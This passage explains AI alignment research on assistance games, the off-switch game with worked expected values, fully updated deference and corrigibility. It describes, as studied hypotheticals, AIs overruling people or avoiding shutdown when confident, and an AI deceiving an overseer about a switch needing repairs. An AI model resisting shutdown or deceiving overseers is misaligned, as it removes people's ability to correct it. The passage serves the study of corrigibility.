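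A defender of the general approach argued that an AI can handle new cases without human feelings, as long as it can predict how people would judge them. The defender also expected that people could understand an AI's unfamiliar concepts, just as someone from the desert can understand snow. Byrnes answered that people judge new things partly by noticing how they feel about them. He said a program that could reproduce this would in effect be an AI with human social instincts, and he didn't see what a second AI that consulted it would add.

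In his review of the year, *My AGI safety research* (December 2025), Byrnes described severe problems with both of his plans. He disliked that this plan clashed with an AI that never stops learning. It also unnerved him that the result would be unlike any agent that has existed, whereas at least a few people with human social instincts turn out wise and kind. He had also realised that the plans differ less than he had thought, because both depend on how long programmers keep correcting the AI's desires.

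By the time of the *Notes*, he was much more pessimistic about the plan without social drives. He thinks programmers might make an AI want something simple or concrete, but he doesn't know how they would make it want something like "what people would want if they knew more".

### An AI that doesn't know what you want

In an assistance game, a person and an AI share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The AI starts with a range of guesses and improves them by watching what the person does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set out the mathematics in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The AI updates its guesses with Bayes' rule:

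chance of a goal after seeing an action ∝ chance of that action given the goal × chance of the goal before

Suppose the AI thinks it equally likely that Harriet prefers paperclips or staples. She makes staples 90% of the time if she prefers them and 10% of the time if she prefers paperclips. After watching her make staples once, the AI is 90% sure she prefers them.

Harriet may also change what she does to teach the AI. In an example from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), she can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 49 cents to her and a staple 51. Two staples would be worth $1.02, and one of each $1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot might make 90 more, worth $45.90, when 50 of each would be worth $50. Harriet does better to make one of each, which loses her two cents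 but shows the robot that she wants both.

This design removes the usual reason for a false report, because the AI's reward depends on whether the task succeeded and it gains nothing by fooling the overseer. Training an AI this way is difficult because nobody can directly observe what real people truly want. In a simulation, programmers can invent a person with a known goal and calculate the reward from it. With real people, any practical reward has to rely on something like their ratings or a model of their behaviour, and both can be wrong.

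### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*, also from 2016. In the game, an AI with a plan can act on it at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a person decides whether to press the off switch.

Suppose the plan is worth +10 if it is what the person wants and −10 if it isn't, and the AI thinks it is right with probability p. If the AI acts at once, the average result is:

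10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

If it waits for a person who never makes mistakes, the person allows the good plans and stops the bad ones, which gives an average of 10p. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the average is:

10p − 10e

Waiting is better than acting whenever e is less than 1 − p, so the AI defers as long as it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

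| How sure the AI is | Acts at once | Waits for a perfect judge | Waits for someone who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

When the AI is 70% certain, it does better by waiting for either person. At 95%, it waits for the perfect judge but overrules the ordinary one. When it is completely certain, it gains nothing by waiting for anyone.

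Once the AI has learned all it expects to learn from people, it gains no more useful information by letting them stop it. It may still be uncertain, but it will act on its best guess. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

An AI that is certain about what people value is dangerous if it is wrong, though a supporter could answer that it doesn't need correcting if it is right. Programmers can cause this error by leaving the truth out of the AI's starting guesses. For example, if the list of things people might value doesn't include quiet, an AI planning an airport will never learn that the neighbours want to sleep. When they try to switch it off, it will conclude that they have made a mistake. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) constructed cases in which similar errors remove the AI's reason to obey a shutdown command. He argued for systems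 that would still obey even if only one small, carefully checked part worked correctly.

*Should Robots Be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that a robot that works out what people want can do better than one that follows every order literally, because people sometimes give orders that don't serve their own wishes. But the advantage shrinks when the robot misjudges what people care about or how rational they are, and the researchers suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

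The original game also assumes that the person can see what the AI sees. Garber and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that the AI's best strategy sometimes involves avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational, because the person may press the switch only for lack of a fact the AI has. Letting the two communicate doesn't always help, since limited communication can make the AI defer less. This is a serious problem for very capable AI, which would nearly always know things its overseers don't.

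### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings, because the AI has to plan for every goal the person might have. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) made them work on a much larger scale in *AssistanceZero*. Their assistant helps someone build a house in the block-building game Minecraft without being told what the house should look like, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

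The method extends AlphaZero with a neural network that predicts what the person will do next and how much reward an action will bring. The assistant uses these predictions to plan while it is still unsure of the goal. In simulations, it did better than assistants trained by imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning. When people played with it, they needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings.

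These results counter the complaint that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy problems. They don't show whether such an AI would accept being stopped, because the assistant had no off switch to disable. The assistant also trained on houses whose designs the researchers already knew, so they didn't have to find out what people really want.

### What if the AI is sure it's right?

Suppose an AI is 95% sure of its plan, and a person who is wrong 10% of the time tells it to stop. In the off-switch game, overruling the person has an expected value of 9 and waiting has an expected value of 8.5, so an AI whose only reason to defer is its own uncertainty goes ahead.

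Approval reward would give the AI a reason to wait that doesn't depend on uncertainty. If overruling people makes the AI ashamed, and the shame lowers its reward by c, going ahead is worth only 9 − c. Any c above 0.5 is then enough to make it wait, and a c above 1 is enough even when the AI is completely certain. As with honesty, though, c would have to grow with the value of the plan.

The truth-seeking nerd is proud of honesty, so its shame would mostly concern deceiving people. If it thought people were wrong, it would tell them, and it would at least be reluctant to hide a plan to go ahead anyway. That warning would be valuable if people still had time to act on it. But a love of understanding gives the AI no reason to stop when told to. Byrnes would have to rely on the rest of its social instincts for that, and on limiting its concern for the future.

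How the AI with a labelled concept treats its off switch depends on the concept. If it wants human flourishing and is confident that its plan would bring this about, the off switch is an obstacle to that plan. Programmers could instead make it want to accept correction, and it would then avoid any plan it recognised as resistance. But it might not recognise every case, and could see persuading Hugh that the switch needs a week of repairs as routine maintenance.
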